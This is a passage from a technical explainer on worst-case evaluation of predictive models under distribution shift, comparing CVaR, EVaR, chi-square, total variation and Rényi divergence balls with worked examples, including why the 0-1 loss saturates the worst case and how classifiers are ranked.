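CVaR's worst-case distribution drops eight of the ten points and splits the probability equally between the other two, while EVaR's keeps all ten but puts almost 85% of the probability on the point with the largest loss. Under EVaR, the second-largest loss, 1.5, has only 0.73 times its training probability. Both distributions have a KL divergence of 1.609 nats from the training distribution, but EVaR's has a higher mean loss because it puts more probability on the largest loss.

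Since every point keeps some weight, EVaR responds to changes that do not affect CVaR. If the loss of 0.4 rises to 0.6, CVaR at α = 0.2 is still 2.25, whereas EVaR rises by about 0.003. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti) calls this property strict monotonicity and states that EVaR has it for a broad class of losses, including all continuous distributions, while VaR and CVaR do not. The property may matter little in practice when most of the weight is on the largest loss, as in this example.

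EVaR still gives no weight to outcomes with probability zero under P, like the new scanner in the earlier example. When Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss of a zero-probability outcome from 50 to 1,000, EVaR did not change.

To estimate EVaR from a validation sample, the evaluator replaces the expectation in the formula with the sample average and minimises over t. The minimisation is easy because, as Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note, the expression is convex in 1/t. As with CVaR, the estimate is too low on average, both because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average and because minimising over t lowers the estimate further.

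### Unbounded losses

The formula requires E_P[e^(tL)] to be finite for at least one t > 0. Otherwise every bound a_t is infinite, and so is EVaR. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst-case loss over the KL ball is then also infinite at every positive radius.

The reason is that rare events are cheap to make more common. Suppose losses above m have probability p under P, and the adversary raises their share to q. When p is tiny, this costs at most about q × ln(1/p) nats. A radius of r therefore pays for a share of at least r/ln(1/p), which contributes about

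$$\frac{r\,m}{\ln(1/p)}$$

to the mean loss. If the tail is exponential, with p = e^(−m), then ln(1/p) equals m and the contribution is r, however large m is. If the tail is heavier, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than m and the contribution has no limit. Take a loss that exceeds m with probability 1/m² for every m above 1. Its mean under P is 2. With a radius of only 0.05 nats, targeting losses above a million contributes about 1,800 to the mean, and targeting losses above a billion contributes about 1.2 million.

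If some distribution Q has a finite divergence from P and an infinite mean loss, the worst-case mean is infinite however small the ball is. Mixing a small share ε of Q with P gives a distribution whose mean is still infinite but whose divergence from P is at most ε × KL(Q‖P), so it lies in any ball of positive radius once ε is small enough. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, prove more generally that a small ball contains the same kinds of tail as a large one.

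They compare KL balls with balls in what they call α-divergences, which use powers of the likelihood ratio. Here we call the power k, as before, to keep α for the level. The comparison depends on how quickly large losses become rare under P:

- For normal or exponential losses, the KL worst case is finite, even though the ball usually includes distributions with much heavier tails. Balls with k above 1 admit only slightly heavier tails of the same type.
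- For lognormal losses and for Weibull losses with a shape parameter below 1, the KL worst case is infinite. Balls with k above 1 exclude all power laws. With k = 2, for instance, a ball around a lognormal distribution can include other lognormals only if the variance of the logarithm is no more than about twice as large.
- For power laws, the KL worst case is again infinite, but a suitable k gives a reasonable range of alternatives. If the density falls like x⁻⁴ and k = 2, the ball includes power laws whose densities fall faster than x^(−2.5), all of which have finite means.

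Kruse and colleagues conclude that neither kind of ball suits the middle group, because KL is too pessimistic and the power divergences rule out plausible heavier tails. They construct a family of divergences between the two, tailored to P, and illustrate it with a Weibull model of a solar particle event, for which the KL worst case is infinite. They assume that the true mean is finite when they call KL too pessimistic. An evaluator who cannot rule out an infinite mean would have less reason to agree.

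Changing the loss function can change whether a model's EVaR is finite. If the model's prediction errors follow a Laplace distribution, the absolute error has an exponential tail and a finite EVaR. The squared error has a Weibull tail with shape 1/2, so its EVaR is infinite at every α below 1. CVaR is finite for both losses. For any non-negative loss, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, because no weight exceeds 1/α.

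The largest loss in a validation sample is always finite, so the estimated EVaR is finite even when the true EVaR is infinite. In that case, the estimate tends to keep rising as the sample grows. An evaluator with an unbounded loss should therefore examine the tail of the loss distribution before relying on the estimate, or use a loss with a justified upper limit.

When losses have roughly exponential tails, E_P[e^(tL)] can be finite up to some largest t and infinite beyond it. Breuer and Csiszár show that for some of these distributions and a large enough radius, the worst-case loss is finite but no distribution in the ball attains it. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler's result on the worst distribution misses this case because they assume that the best t lies strictly inside the range where this expectation is finite, but it can lie at the end. The value of EVaR is unaffected.

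### What α means for EVaR

An evaluator can set CVaR's α to match the size of a real group, as in the warfarin example. For EVaR, α only sets the radius of the ball, and the distributions in the ball need not be subpopulations of size α.

The distribution of a group with probability exactly α has likelihood ratio 1/α inside the group and 0 outside, so its KL divergence from P is exactly −ln α. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2018) uses the same kind of distribution as an example whose Rényi entropy does not depend on the order. If P contains such a group, the EVaR ball is the smallest KL ball that includes every subpopulation of size α or more. But it also includes many other shifts, such as the one that takes a group from 1% of the data to about half.

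The size of the worst subpopulation whose mean loss equals EVaR depends on the model's loss distribution. EVaR at α = 0.2 equals CVaR at an α of about 0.13 for the ten losses, 0.09 for normally distributed losses, and 0.05 for exponential losses. EVaR at α = 0.2 therefore uses the same radius for every model, but the corresponding worst subpopulation can differ in size.

EVaR is stricter than CVaR at the same α, but the order can reverse when the levels differ. The earlier reweighting, which doubles the probability of the two largest losses, has a largest weight of 2, so the CVaR set includes it when α ≤ 0.5. Its KL divergence is 0.105 nats, so the EVaR ball includes it when α is at most about 0.90. If the evaluator sets each level so that the set is just large enough to include this shift, CVaR is 1.18 and EVaR is about 1.10. EVaR is lower here because the KL ball of that radius leaves out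 many of the distributions that the CVaR set allows.

A known shift can therefore guide the choice of radius, but the evaluator must calculate its KL divergence rather than infer it from a group's size. Without such a shift, the evaluator has little basis for choosing the radius. Breuer and Csiszár write that it "has to be chosen by hand", and Kruse and colleagues find it harder to choose than the heaviest tail the evaluator considers realistic.

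## Other divergences, and why all of them see only the distribution of the loss

Besides capping the weights or using a KL ball, an evaluator can limit a distribution shift with the chi-square divergence, total variation or any other f-divergence, and each gives a different worst-case loss. These methods share a dual formula. They also share the limitation that two models with the same distribution of losses always get the same worst-case loss, even if one of them makes all its mistakes in a single hospital.

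### A formula for any f-divergence ball

Duchi and Namkoong take the general formula from Ben-Tal and colleagues and from Shapiro. For a ball of radius r > 0, the worst-case loss equals

$$\inf_{\lambda \ge 0,\;\eta}\left\{\eta + \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{L-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]\right\}, \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_{w \ge 0}\{sw - f(w)\}.$$

The function f\* is the convex conjugate of f. The number λ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and η keeps the average weight at 1.

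It is easy to see why the formula gives an upper bound. For any weights w in the ball and any λ > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[wL] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(L-\eta)] \le \eta + \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(L-\eta) - \lambda f(w)\big],$$

because E_P[f(w)] is at most r. If we now choose, separately for each data point, the weight that makes the last bracket as large as possible, we get the expression in the formula. Every pair (λ, η) therefore gives an upper bound, and the theorem states that the lowest of these bounds is the worst-case loss itself.

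The bracket also gives the shape of the worst weights. If f is smooth and λ is positive, the best weight for a data point satisfies

$$f'(w) = \frac{L-\eta}{\lambda},$$

or is zero if no positive weight does. For the KL divergence f′(w) = ln w + 1, so w is an exponential function of the loss. This is the exponential tilting of EVaR, with t = 1/λ.

### Chi-square, Cressie–Read and total variation

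For the chi-square divergence, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), so the weight is zero below some loss threshold and increases linearly with the loss above it.

The Cressie–Read family contains both cases. Its members are

$$f_k(w) = \frac{w^k - kw + k - 1}{k(k-1)}.$$

At k = 2 this is half the chi-square function, and as k approaches 1 it becomes the KL function. For k above 1, the worst weights are proportional to

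$$(L-\eta)_+^{1/(k-1)}$$

for a suitable threshold η. At k = 1.5 the weight grows with the square of the excess over the threshold, at k = 2 with the excess itself, and at k = 3 with its square root. As k grows further the power approaches zero and the weights flatten into the two-level pattern of CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong eliminate λ for this family, which leaves a search over η alone:

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \big(1 + k(k-1)r\big)^{1/k}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\right\}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

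For a non-negative loss, this is finite whenever L raised to the power k\* has a finite mean. With chi-square, a finite variance is enough.

Total variation behaves differently because its function, ½|w − 1|, grows only linearly in w. Moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the radius however much of it lands on one data point. The adversary therefore moves probability r from the lowest losses to the highest loss. With r = 0.2, this raises the mean of the ten losses from 0.65 to 1.24. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius.

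To compare the divergences, we can give each one the smallest ball that contains every subpopulation making up at least a fifth of the data. A subpopulation with probability exactly α has divergence αf(1/α) + (1 − α)f(0), and no larger subpopulation has more. At α = 0.2 the radius is 4 for chi-square, 1.609 nats for KL and 0.8 for total variation. The worst weights on the ten losses are then:

| Loss | CVaR | Chi-square | KL (EVaR) | Total variation |
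|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 (six points) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 5 | 6.47 | 8.47 | 9 |
| **Worst-case loss** | **2.25** | **2.41** | **2.68** | **2.85** |

The more slowly f grows for large weights, the more probability the adversary puts on the single largest loss. The mathematics does not determine which divergence is right for a given deployment. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of f and radius an important open question. As a heuristic, they suggest splitting the available data into deliberately dissimilar groups and using the variation between them as a proxy for future shifts.

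### Rényi balls, from EVaR to CVaR

The Rényi divergences connect three of the four columns in the table. Pichler and Schlotter prove that the Rényi divergence of a given shift never falls as the order k rises. If we hold the radius at −ln α, the ball therefore shrinks as k grows, and the worst-case loss falls from EVaR at order 1 towards CVaR as the order goes to infinity. At order 2 the ball contains the weights with E_P[w²] ≤ 1/α, which is exactly the chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1. For every order above 1, the worst-case loss is

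$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \alpha^{-1/k_*}\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}\right\}.$$

In the limit of infinite order k\* is 1, and this becomes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR.

Orders between 0 and 1 give worst cases at least as high as EVaR. Pichler and Schlotter show that these worst cases are finite only for bounded losses. At order ½ and α = 0.2, the worst case for the ten losses is 2.95, close to the maximum of 3.0.

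Pichler and Schlotter credit Ahmadi-Javid with the idea of replacing the KL divergence in EVaR with other divergences. He called the resulting measures g-entropic, where g is the convex function we call f. CVaR, EVaR, and the chi-square and total variation worst cases are all g-entropic.

*Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (Zou, 2026) replaces the fixed level with a function of the loss size that is strict for moderate losses and milder for extreme ones. At each threshold x, Zou takes the smaller of x and the risk measure at that threshold's level, then the highest result over all x. If we apply this to CVaR with α = 0.1 for thresholds up to 2 and α = 0.5 above, the ten losses score 2.0. Adding 1 to every loss raises the score only to 2.18, whereas a worst-case expected loss would rise by exactly 1. Zou proves that this additivity, like convexity, holds only when the level is constant,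 so a measure with a varying level is not coherent and has no corresponding uncertainty set.

### Why the features drop out

An adversary who chooses weights w(x, y) could in principle use everything in the data, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the diagnosis. Over an f-divergence ball this freedom is worth nothing. Take any weights in the ball, and replace the weight of each data point with the average weight of all data with the same loss:

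$$\bar w(L) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X,Y)\,\big|\,L\big].$$

The new weights are non-negative and still average to 1. The expected loss stays the same, because the averaging only moves weight between data points whose losses are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\bar w L] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbb{E}_P[w\,|\,L]\;L\big] = \mathbb{E}_P[wL].$$

The divergence does not rise. Since f is convex, Jensen's inequality applies at each value of the loss:

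$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(\bar w)] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(\mathbb{E}_P[w\,|\,L])\big] \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbb{E}_P[f(w)\,|\,L]\big] = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)].$$

So for every shift in the ball, the ball also contains a shift that depends only on the loss and gives the same expected loss. The worst case over all weights therefore equals the worst case over weights of the form w(L), and this depends only on the distribution of L. The proof also covers CVaR and the Rényi balls, because each of their uncertainty sets is an f-divergence ball or a limit of such balls.

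The same kind of averaging shows that the worst weights rise with the loss. Suppose a lower loss had a larger weight than a higher one. Replacing both weights with their average would move probability from the lower loss to the higher one, which raises the expected loss, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence would not increase. The original weights were therefore not the worst.

A risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the loss. Zou considers only law-invariant measures, on the grounds that a risk measure must be estimable from observed data. That is a good reason when only the losses can be observed. Someone evaluating a predictive model usually also has the features, which a law-invariant measure does not use.

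### Two classifiers with 80% accuracy

Suppose one hospital supplies a fifth of the training distribution. Classifier A is wrong on a random fifth of all cases, spread evenly over the hospitals. Classifier B is wrong on every case from that hospital and right everywhere else. Both have an error rate of 20%.

If the hospital's share of the data doubles to 40%, A's error rate stays at 20%, while B's rises to 40%. Yet the KL ball of radius 0.105 nats gives a worst-case error rate of 40% for both. So do the chi-square ball of radius 0.25, the total variation ball of radius 0.2 and CVaR at α = 0.5.

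The difference between A and B disappears in the averaging step. When the hospital's share doubles, its cases get weight 2 and all others get weight 0.75. For B, every wrong answer has weight 2 and every right answer has weight 0.75, so averaging leaves the weights unchanged. For A, a fifth of the wrong answers come from the hospital, so their average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and the same is true of the right answers. This shift is therefore equivalent to no shift for A. To reach a 40% error rate, the adversary has to double the share of A's wrong answers directly, although no recorded attribute distinguishes them from the right ones.

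With the 0-1 loss, the error rate determines the entire distribution of the loss. Every measure in this section is then a non-decreasing function of the error rate, so it can never rank a less accurate model as safer than a more accurate one. It also gives equally accurate models the same score, so it cannot show which of them is more fragile.

Treating A and B alike has some merit. The errors of A look random given the recorded features, but they may have an unrecorded cause, such as a fault in some of the scanners, that could become more common. A score that ignores the features covers this possibility even if nobody thinks of it. The drawback, as Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge, is that the score is more conservative than methods that let only the inputs shift, because the ball also allows the relation between inputs and answers to change. If the evaluator permits only weights that depend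 on chosen attributes, the proof no longer applies, since averaging over the loss can produce weights outside the permitted set, and A and B can receive different scores.

### How far the worst case is a tail average

Duchi and Namkoong write that protecting against worst-case shifts is "equivalent to optimizing the tail-performance of a model", because only losses above the threshold η count in the formula for k above 1. The statement is exact for CVaR, which is the mean of the worst α-fraction of losses. For the other divergences, whether it holds depends on the radius, since η can lie below every loss, so that all of them count.

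Near w = 1, a smooth f is close to ½f″(1)(w − 1)². A small ball therefore limits the variance of the weights to about 2r/f″(1). The expected loss under the shift is the ordinary mean plus the covariance of w and L, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. It reaches that maximum when w − 1 is proportional to L − E_P[L]. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is therefore approximately

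$$\mathbb{E}_P[L] + \sqrt{\frac{2r}{f''(1)}}\;\mathrm{SD}_P(L).$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded losses, with an error that shrinks faster than √r, and credit Lam with a version for KL balls around an empirical distribution. The multiplier of the standard deviation is √r for chi-square and √(2r) for KL.

For chi-square, the approximation is exact until the radius is large enough to give the smallest loss zero weight. On the ten losses, whose standard deviation is 0.887, that happens at a radius of about 1.86. At r = 0.25, the worst case is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.887 = 1.09. The threshold η is −1.12, which is below every loss, so the "tail" above it is the entire distribution.

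For KL the change is gradual:

| KL radius (nats) | Mean plus √(2r) × SD | Exact worst case | Weight on the smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 0.39 |
| 1.61 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 0.06 |

At the smallest radius, the KL worst case gives little information beyond the mean and standard deviation of the model's loss. At the largest radius, it puts 85% of the probability on one data point, so it is fair to call the result tail performance. The word "tail" can mislead even for CVaR, which at α = 0.9 averages the loss over the worst 90% of the data.

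The approximation needs a smooth f, so it doesn't cover total variation, whose function has a kink at w = 1. For total variation, the worst case rises linearly with r when r is small. For the ten losses, it is 0.65 + 3r up to r = 0.1, and the slope depends on the highest and lowest losses, not on the standard deviation.

Kuhn and colleagues remark that the loss need not be bounded when f grows faster than w. Their example is a normally distributed loss and a KL ball, for which the approximation is exact at every radius. Faster growth alone is not sufficient, since the worst case over a KL ball is infinite for a lognormal loss.

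### How much data the estimate needs

The evaluator has to estimate all these quantities from a sample of losses. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, works out how many examples this takes when the losses lie between −B and B. (Li and colleagues, who studied worst-case subpopulations, are a different group.)

The answer depends on how fast f(w)/w grows for large w. Li shows that capping the weights at M lowers the worst-case loss by at most B·r·M/f(M). To keep the reduction below ε, the cap must be roughly Br/ε for chi-square, but exponential in Br/ε for KL. CVaR already caps weights at 1/α. For total variation, M/f(M) does not approach zero as M grows, so no cap is guaranteed to be high enough. A higher cap lets rarer data points determine the result, and a sample is more likely to miss them.

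Li's results for an error of at most ε, leaving out logarithmic factors, are as follows:

| Uncertainty set | Examples needed in the least favourable case |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B²/(αε²) |
| Cressie–Read, k > 1 | (B/ε) to the power 2 or k/(k − 1), whichever is larger |
| KL | exponential in Br/ε |
| Total variation, Hellinger, Cressie–Read with k < 1 | no limit |

Chi-square thus has the same rate in ε as an ordinary mean. At k = 1.25 the power is 5, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

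For KL, Li describes the upper and lower bounds as matching in their exponential dependence, but the constants in the exponents differ by a factor of eight, so the bounds are still far apart. Even the lower bound implies that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1 nats, no method can guarantee an error below 0.005 from about 20,000 examples, or below 0.0025 from about 6 million.

The last row of the table follows from a simple example. A model has a loss of 1 on one case in a million and 0 on all others. We again match the balls to a subpopulation size, this time α = 0.9. The worst-case loss is then about 0.000001 for CVaR, 0.0003 for chi-square, 0.012 for KL and 0.1 for total variation. A sample of 500,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no failure, in which case the estimates of all four are 0. That error is negligible for CVaR but is 0.1 for total variation. If the failure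 were rarer, we would need a larger sample to detect it, and the error for total variation would be no smaller. Li proves that no other estimator avoids the problem, because we can't tell from the sample whether a model fails very rarely or never.

These results hold for the least favourable distributions, and most evaluations are easier. For a classifier with a 20% error rate and a KL radius of 0.105 nats, a small mistake in the estimated error rate changes the worst-case error rate by about 1.3 times as much. With 2,000 validation examples, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for the error rate and about 1.1 for the worst case.

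Li also points out that the difficulty with total variation comes from requiring Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P. The full ball drops this requirement, so its worst case depends on the highest loss that is possible at all. For a bounded loss such as the 0-1 loss, the evaluator knows this maximum in advance, so the sample no longer has to contain a rare failure.

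## Why the 0-1 loss drives the worst case to its maximum

Under the 0-1 loss, every error has the maximum loss of 1, so an adversary who gives every correct prediction zero weight raises the average loss to 1. If the classifier errs fairly often, even a moderate ball contains this shift. Thams and colleagues use a classifier with 80% accuracy to illustrate that CVaR and EVaR can be very conservative. For this classifier, both measures equal 1.0 at every α of 0.2 or less, so its worst-case accuracy at those levels is zero.

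### The classifier with 80% accuracy

Let p be the error rate under the training distribution and q the error rate under a shifted one. Since the worst weights depend only on the loss, the adversary needs just two of them:

$$w = \frac{q}{p} \;\text{ on wrong answers}, \qquad w = \frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\text{ on right answers}.$$

CVaR allows no weight above 1/α. The weight on wrong answers is the larger one, so q can be at most p/α, and of course at most 1:

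$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; p/\alpha\}.$$

For EVaR, the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

and EVaR is the largest q for which this is at most −ln α. The divergence grows as q moves up from p, and at q = 1 it equals ln(1/p). The adversary can therefore reach an error rate of 1 exactly when ln(1/p) ≤ −ln α, which means α ≤ p. For the classifier with 80% accuracy, ln(1/0.2) = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609 nats, which is the calculation that Thams and colleagues give. They explain the CVaR result by saying that over 20% of the examples are misclassified. The figure is exactly 20%, which is enough.

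When α is above p, computing EVaR generally requires a numerical search over q. The table gives the results for p = 0.2, along with those for chi-square and total variation balls. Each of these balls is again just large enough to contain every subpopulation that makes up at least an α-fraction of the data. The radius is 1/α − 1 for chi-square and 1 − α for total variation.

| Level α | CVaR | Chi-square | EVaR | Total variation |
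|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.747 | 0.700 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.893 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EVaR becomes large well before it reaches 1. The value of 0.5 at α = 0.8 is exact, because kl(½‖p) = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), so EVaR equals one half at

$$\alpha = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

For a classifier with 99% accuracy, this α is about 0.2. Its CVaR at that level is only 0.05, so the choice between the two measures matters a great deal for accurate models. It makes no difference for the classifier with 80% accuracy at α = 0.2.

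### The saturation radius for any divergence

The four measures in the table all reach 1 at α = 0.2, and this is not a coincidence. Suppose that the maximum loss has probability p under P, whatever the loss function. For the mean loss under Q to equal the maximum, Q must put all its probability on the data points with the maximum loss. The weights are then 0 on all other points and average 1/p on these. By Jensen's inequality, uneven weights on these points cost at least as much divergence as equal ones, so the cheapest such Q has w = 1/p throughout. Its divergence is

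$$p\,f(1/p) + (1-p)\,f(0).$$

A ball with at least this radius contains that Q, so the worst-case loss is the maximum. With a smaller radius, the worst case stays below the maximum. This is because a shift whose mean loss is close to the maximum must put nearly all its probability on losses close to the maximum, which makes its divergence close to the value above or higher.

The formula gives ln(1/p) for the KL divergence, 1/p − 1 for chi-square and 1 − p for total variation:

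| Probability of the maximum loss | KL radius (nats) | Chi-square radius | Total variation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.609 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.996 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 99 | 0.99 |

Papers scale some of these divergences differently. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, define the chi-square divergence with an extra factor of ½, so its saturation radius for a 20% error rate is 2 instead of 4. Total variation here is half the L1 distance between the distributions. With the full L1 distance, the saturation radius for the same error rate would be 1.6 instead of 0.8.

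*Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) also contains this result for the KL divergence. It considers the lowest expected payoff of an investment, so the extreme value is a minimum. If the extreme payoff has probability μ₀, the worst case reaches it at radius −ln μ₀. The worst distribution at that radius has density 1/μ₀ on the outcomes with the extreme payoff and 0 elsewhere. For a classifier, this is the training distribution restricted to the errors, with the errors in their original proportions. At a larger KL radius, the worst distribution is no longer unique, because the adversary can reweight the errors among themselves without changing the average loss, which is already 1. The calculation therefore does not show which errors matter most.

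The distribution restricted to the errors is itself a subpopulation, of size p, which explains the last row of the earlier table. Each ball in that table contains this subpopulation as soon as α falls to p. The Rényi balls behave in the same way. With w = 1/p on a set of probability p and 0 elsewhere,

$$D_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\ln\big(p\cdot p^{-k}\big) = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

for every order k. CVaR and EVaR both come from Rényi balls of radius −ln α, so they saturate together although they differ at every milder level below α = 1.

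A graded loss usually saturates at a much larger radius. In a validation set of 2,000 examples with no tied losses, only one example has the largest loss, and the estimated EVaR reaches that loss only when the radius is at least ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats. The 0-1 loss saturates at a smaller radius because it assigns the maximum loss to every error, however narrow.

Capping a loss has a similar effect. If we cap the ten losses at 1.5, two of them equal the maximum, so CVaR and EVaR both saturate at 1.5 once α falls to 0.2, instead of 0.1. An evaluator who imposes a cap to keep EVaR finite should therefore check how much of the data lies at or above the cap.

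### Cases in which the worst case never reaches the maximum

The formula for the saturation radius contains f(0), the value f takes when data points are removed altogether. This value is infinite for some divergences, such as the reverse KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), which comes from f(w) = −ln w. If Q gives any part of the training distribution zero probability, this divergence is infinite, so every Q in a ball of finite radius leaves some probability on the examples the model classifies correctly.

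For the classifier with 80% accuracy, the worst-case error rate over a reverse KL ball is about 0.93 at radius 1.609 and about 0.99 at radius 3. Over an ordinary KL ball, it is already 1 at radius 1.609.

Reverse KL can be more conservative than KL even though it does not saturate. Consider a classifier that makes one error in a million cases. At the same radius of 1.609, its worst-case error rate is about 0.15 over the KL ball and about 0.80 over the reverse KL ball. The function −ln w falls as w grows, so giving the errors enormous weights does not in itself increase the divergence. The divergence increases only because the correctly classified cases become less common, and reducing them to a fifth of the data adds about ln 5 ≈ 1.609 nats.

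A bounded loss can also fail to saturate because no data point has exactly the maximum loss. Csiszár and Breuer show that the KL saturation radius is then infinite. For a loss distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, CVaR is 1 − α/2, and EVaR is approximately 1 − α/e for small α. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 0.90 and EVaR is about 0.93. Both approach 1 as α falls, but neither reaches it at any positive α. The worst case over a total variation ball does reach 1, but only at radius 1, the largest possible total variation.

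Csiszár and Breuer also work through an example for reverse KL. After changing the sign, their payoff corresponds to a loss between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − x), so that high losses are less common than low ones. The mean is 1/3. For radii of at least ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19, the worst-case loss is

$$1 - e^{-(r + 1/2)},$$

which is about 0.88 at r = 1.609. Above the radius of 0.19, no distribution in the ball attains this value. Distributions that come close to it put a substantial share of their probability, here about three quarters, very near a loss of 1. To attain the value exactly, they would have to put that share on the loss of 1 itself, which has probability zero under P.

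The evaluator can't detect this from a validation sample, because a finite sample always puts some probability on its largest loss. The estimated EVaR therefore stops rising once it reaches that loss, even if the true EVaR continues to rise.

### Ranking classifiers by their worst case

Saturation removes differences between classifiers. At α = 0.25, the worst cases for six error rates are:

| Error rate | CVaR | EVaR |
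|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |

The last three classifiers tie, even though their error rates differ greatly. EVaR also shrinks the differences between classifiers before it reaches its maximum. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% doubles CVaR but increases EVaR only from 0.81 to 0.96.

When the worst-case 0-1 loss is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this for f-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, where they call the worst-case loss the adversarial risk. For any two classifiers, if the first has an adversarial risk below 1, that risk is lower than the second's exactly when the first has the lower error rate. If the first has an adversarial risk of 1 and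 the second has an error rate at least as high, the second also has an adversarial risk of 1.

The reason is fairly simple when f is finite for all positive weights. Let D(q‖p) be the divergence between error rates q and p, and fix a radius r > 0. Suppose the first classifier has the lower error rate, p₁ < p₂, and its worst-case error rate q₁ is below 1.

If q₁ ≤ p₂, the second classifier's worst case is higher than q₁, because any positive radius allows at least a small rise above p₂. (If p₂ is already 1, the worst case is 1, which is also above q₁.) Otherwise p₂ lies between p₁ and q₁, so we can write p₂ = λp₁ + (1 − λ)q₁ for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Since f-divergences are convex in the two distributions jointly,

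$$D(q_1\|p_2) \;\le\; \lambda\, D(q_1\|p_1) + (1-\lambda)\, D(q_1\|q_1) \;\le\; \lambda r \;<\; r.$$

The shift that raises the second classifier's error rate to q₁ therefore uses only part of the radius. The adversary can use the rest to raise it further, so the second classifier has the higher worst-case error rate.

Below saturation, the worst-case error rate is therefore the ordinary error rate on a different scale. For example, if EVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.747, the error rate is 20%. At saturation, a reader can tell only that the error rate is at least α.

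Hu and colleagues point out that if developers choose a model's settings, such as the strength of regularisation, to minimise adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss, they get the settings that give the fewest errors on the training distribution. Accounting for possible shifts therefore doesn't change the choice. For this reason, Hu and colleagues left adversarial risk out of their experimental results.

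Those experiments illustrate how robust training can raise the worst-case error rate. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, both in the ordinary way and by minimising the worst-case cross-entropy over a KL ball of radius 0.5. Cross-entropy is a continuous loss that is easier to minimise than the 0-1 loss. Robust training gave a higher average error rate on held-out data for every dataset, although for one the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. By the theorem, the worst-case error rate was also higher. On the Satimage dataset, the error rates were 25.2% with ordinary training and 30.8% with robust training, which correspond to worst-case error rates of about 73% and 79% over a KL ball of the same radius.

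Hu and colleagues suggest that the robust method was too sensitive to outliers. They prove that, for models with a single real-valued output, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. A model that is robust when measured by cross-entropy may not be robust when measured by error rate.

### The corresponding result for CVaR

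For CVaR, the ordering follows directly from the formula min{1, p/α}. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to compare deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. Its Proposition 1 shows that a classifier with the lowest error rate on the data in a set of such classifiers also has the lowest CVaR under the 0-1 loss. CVaR therefore gives developers no reason to prefer a classifier with a higher error rate.

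Conversely, if the lowest error rate in the set is below α, only the classifiers with that error rate have the lowest CVaR. If it is α or more, every classifier in the set has a CVaR of 1, so they all have the lowest CVaR, even if their error rates differ.

### Randomised classifiers

The proposition's restriction to deterministic classifiers matters because a randomised classifier's loss on an example can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Such a classifier might pick one of several models at random for each prediction, and its loss is then the probability of a wrong answer.

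Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each with 90% accuracy, whose errors never overlap. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the classifier instead picks one of the five uniformly at random, its expected loss is 0.2 on the half of the examples that one model gets wrong, and 0 on the other half. The average loss is still 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.1 and EVaR are both only 0.2. Both measures still equal the largest loss on any example, which has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

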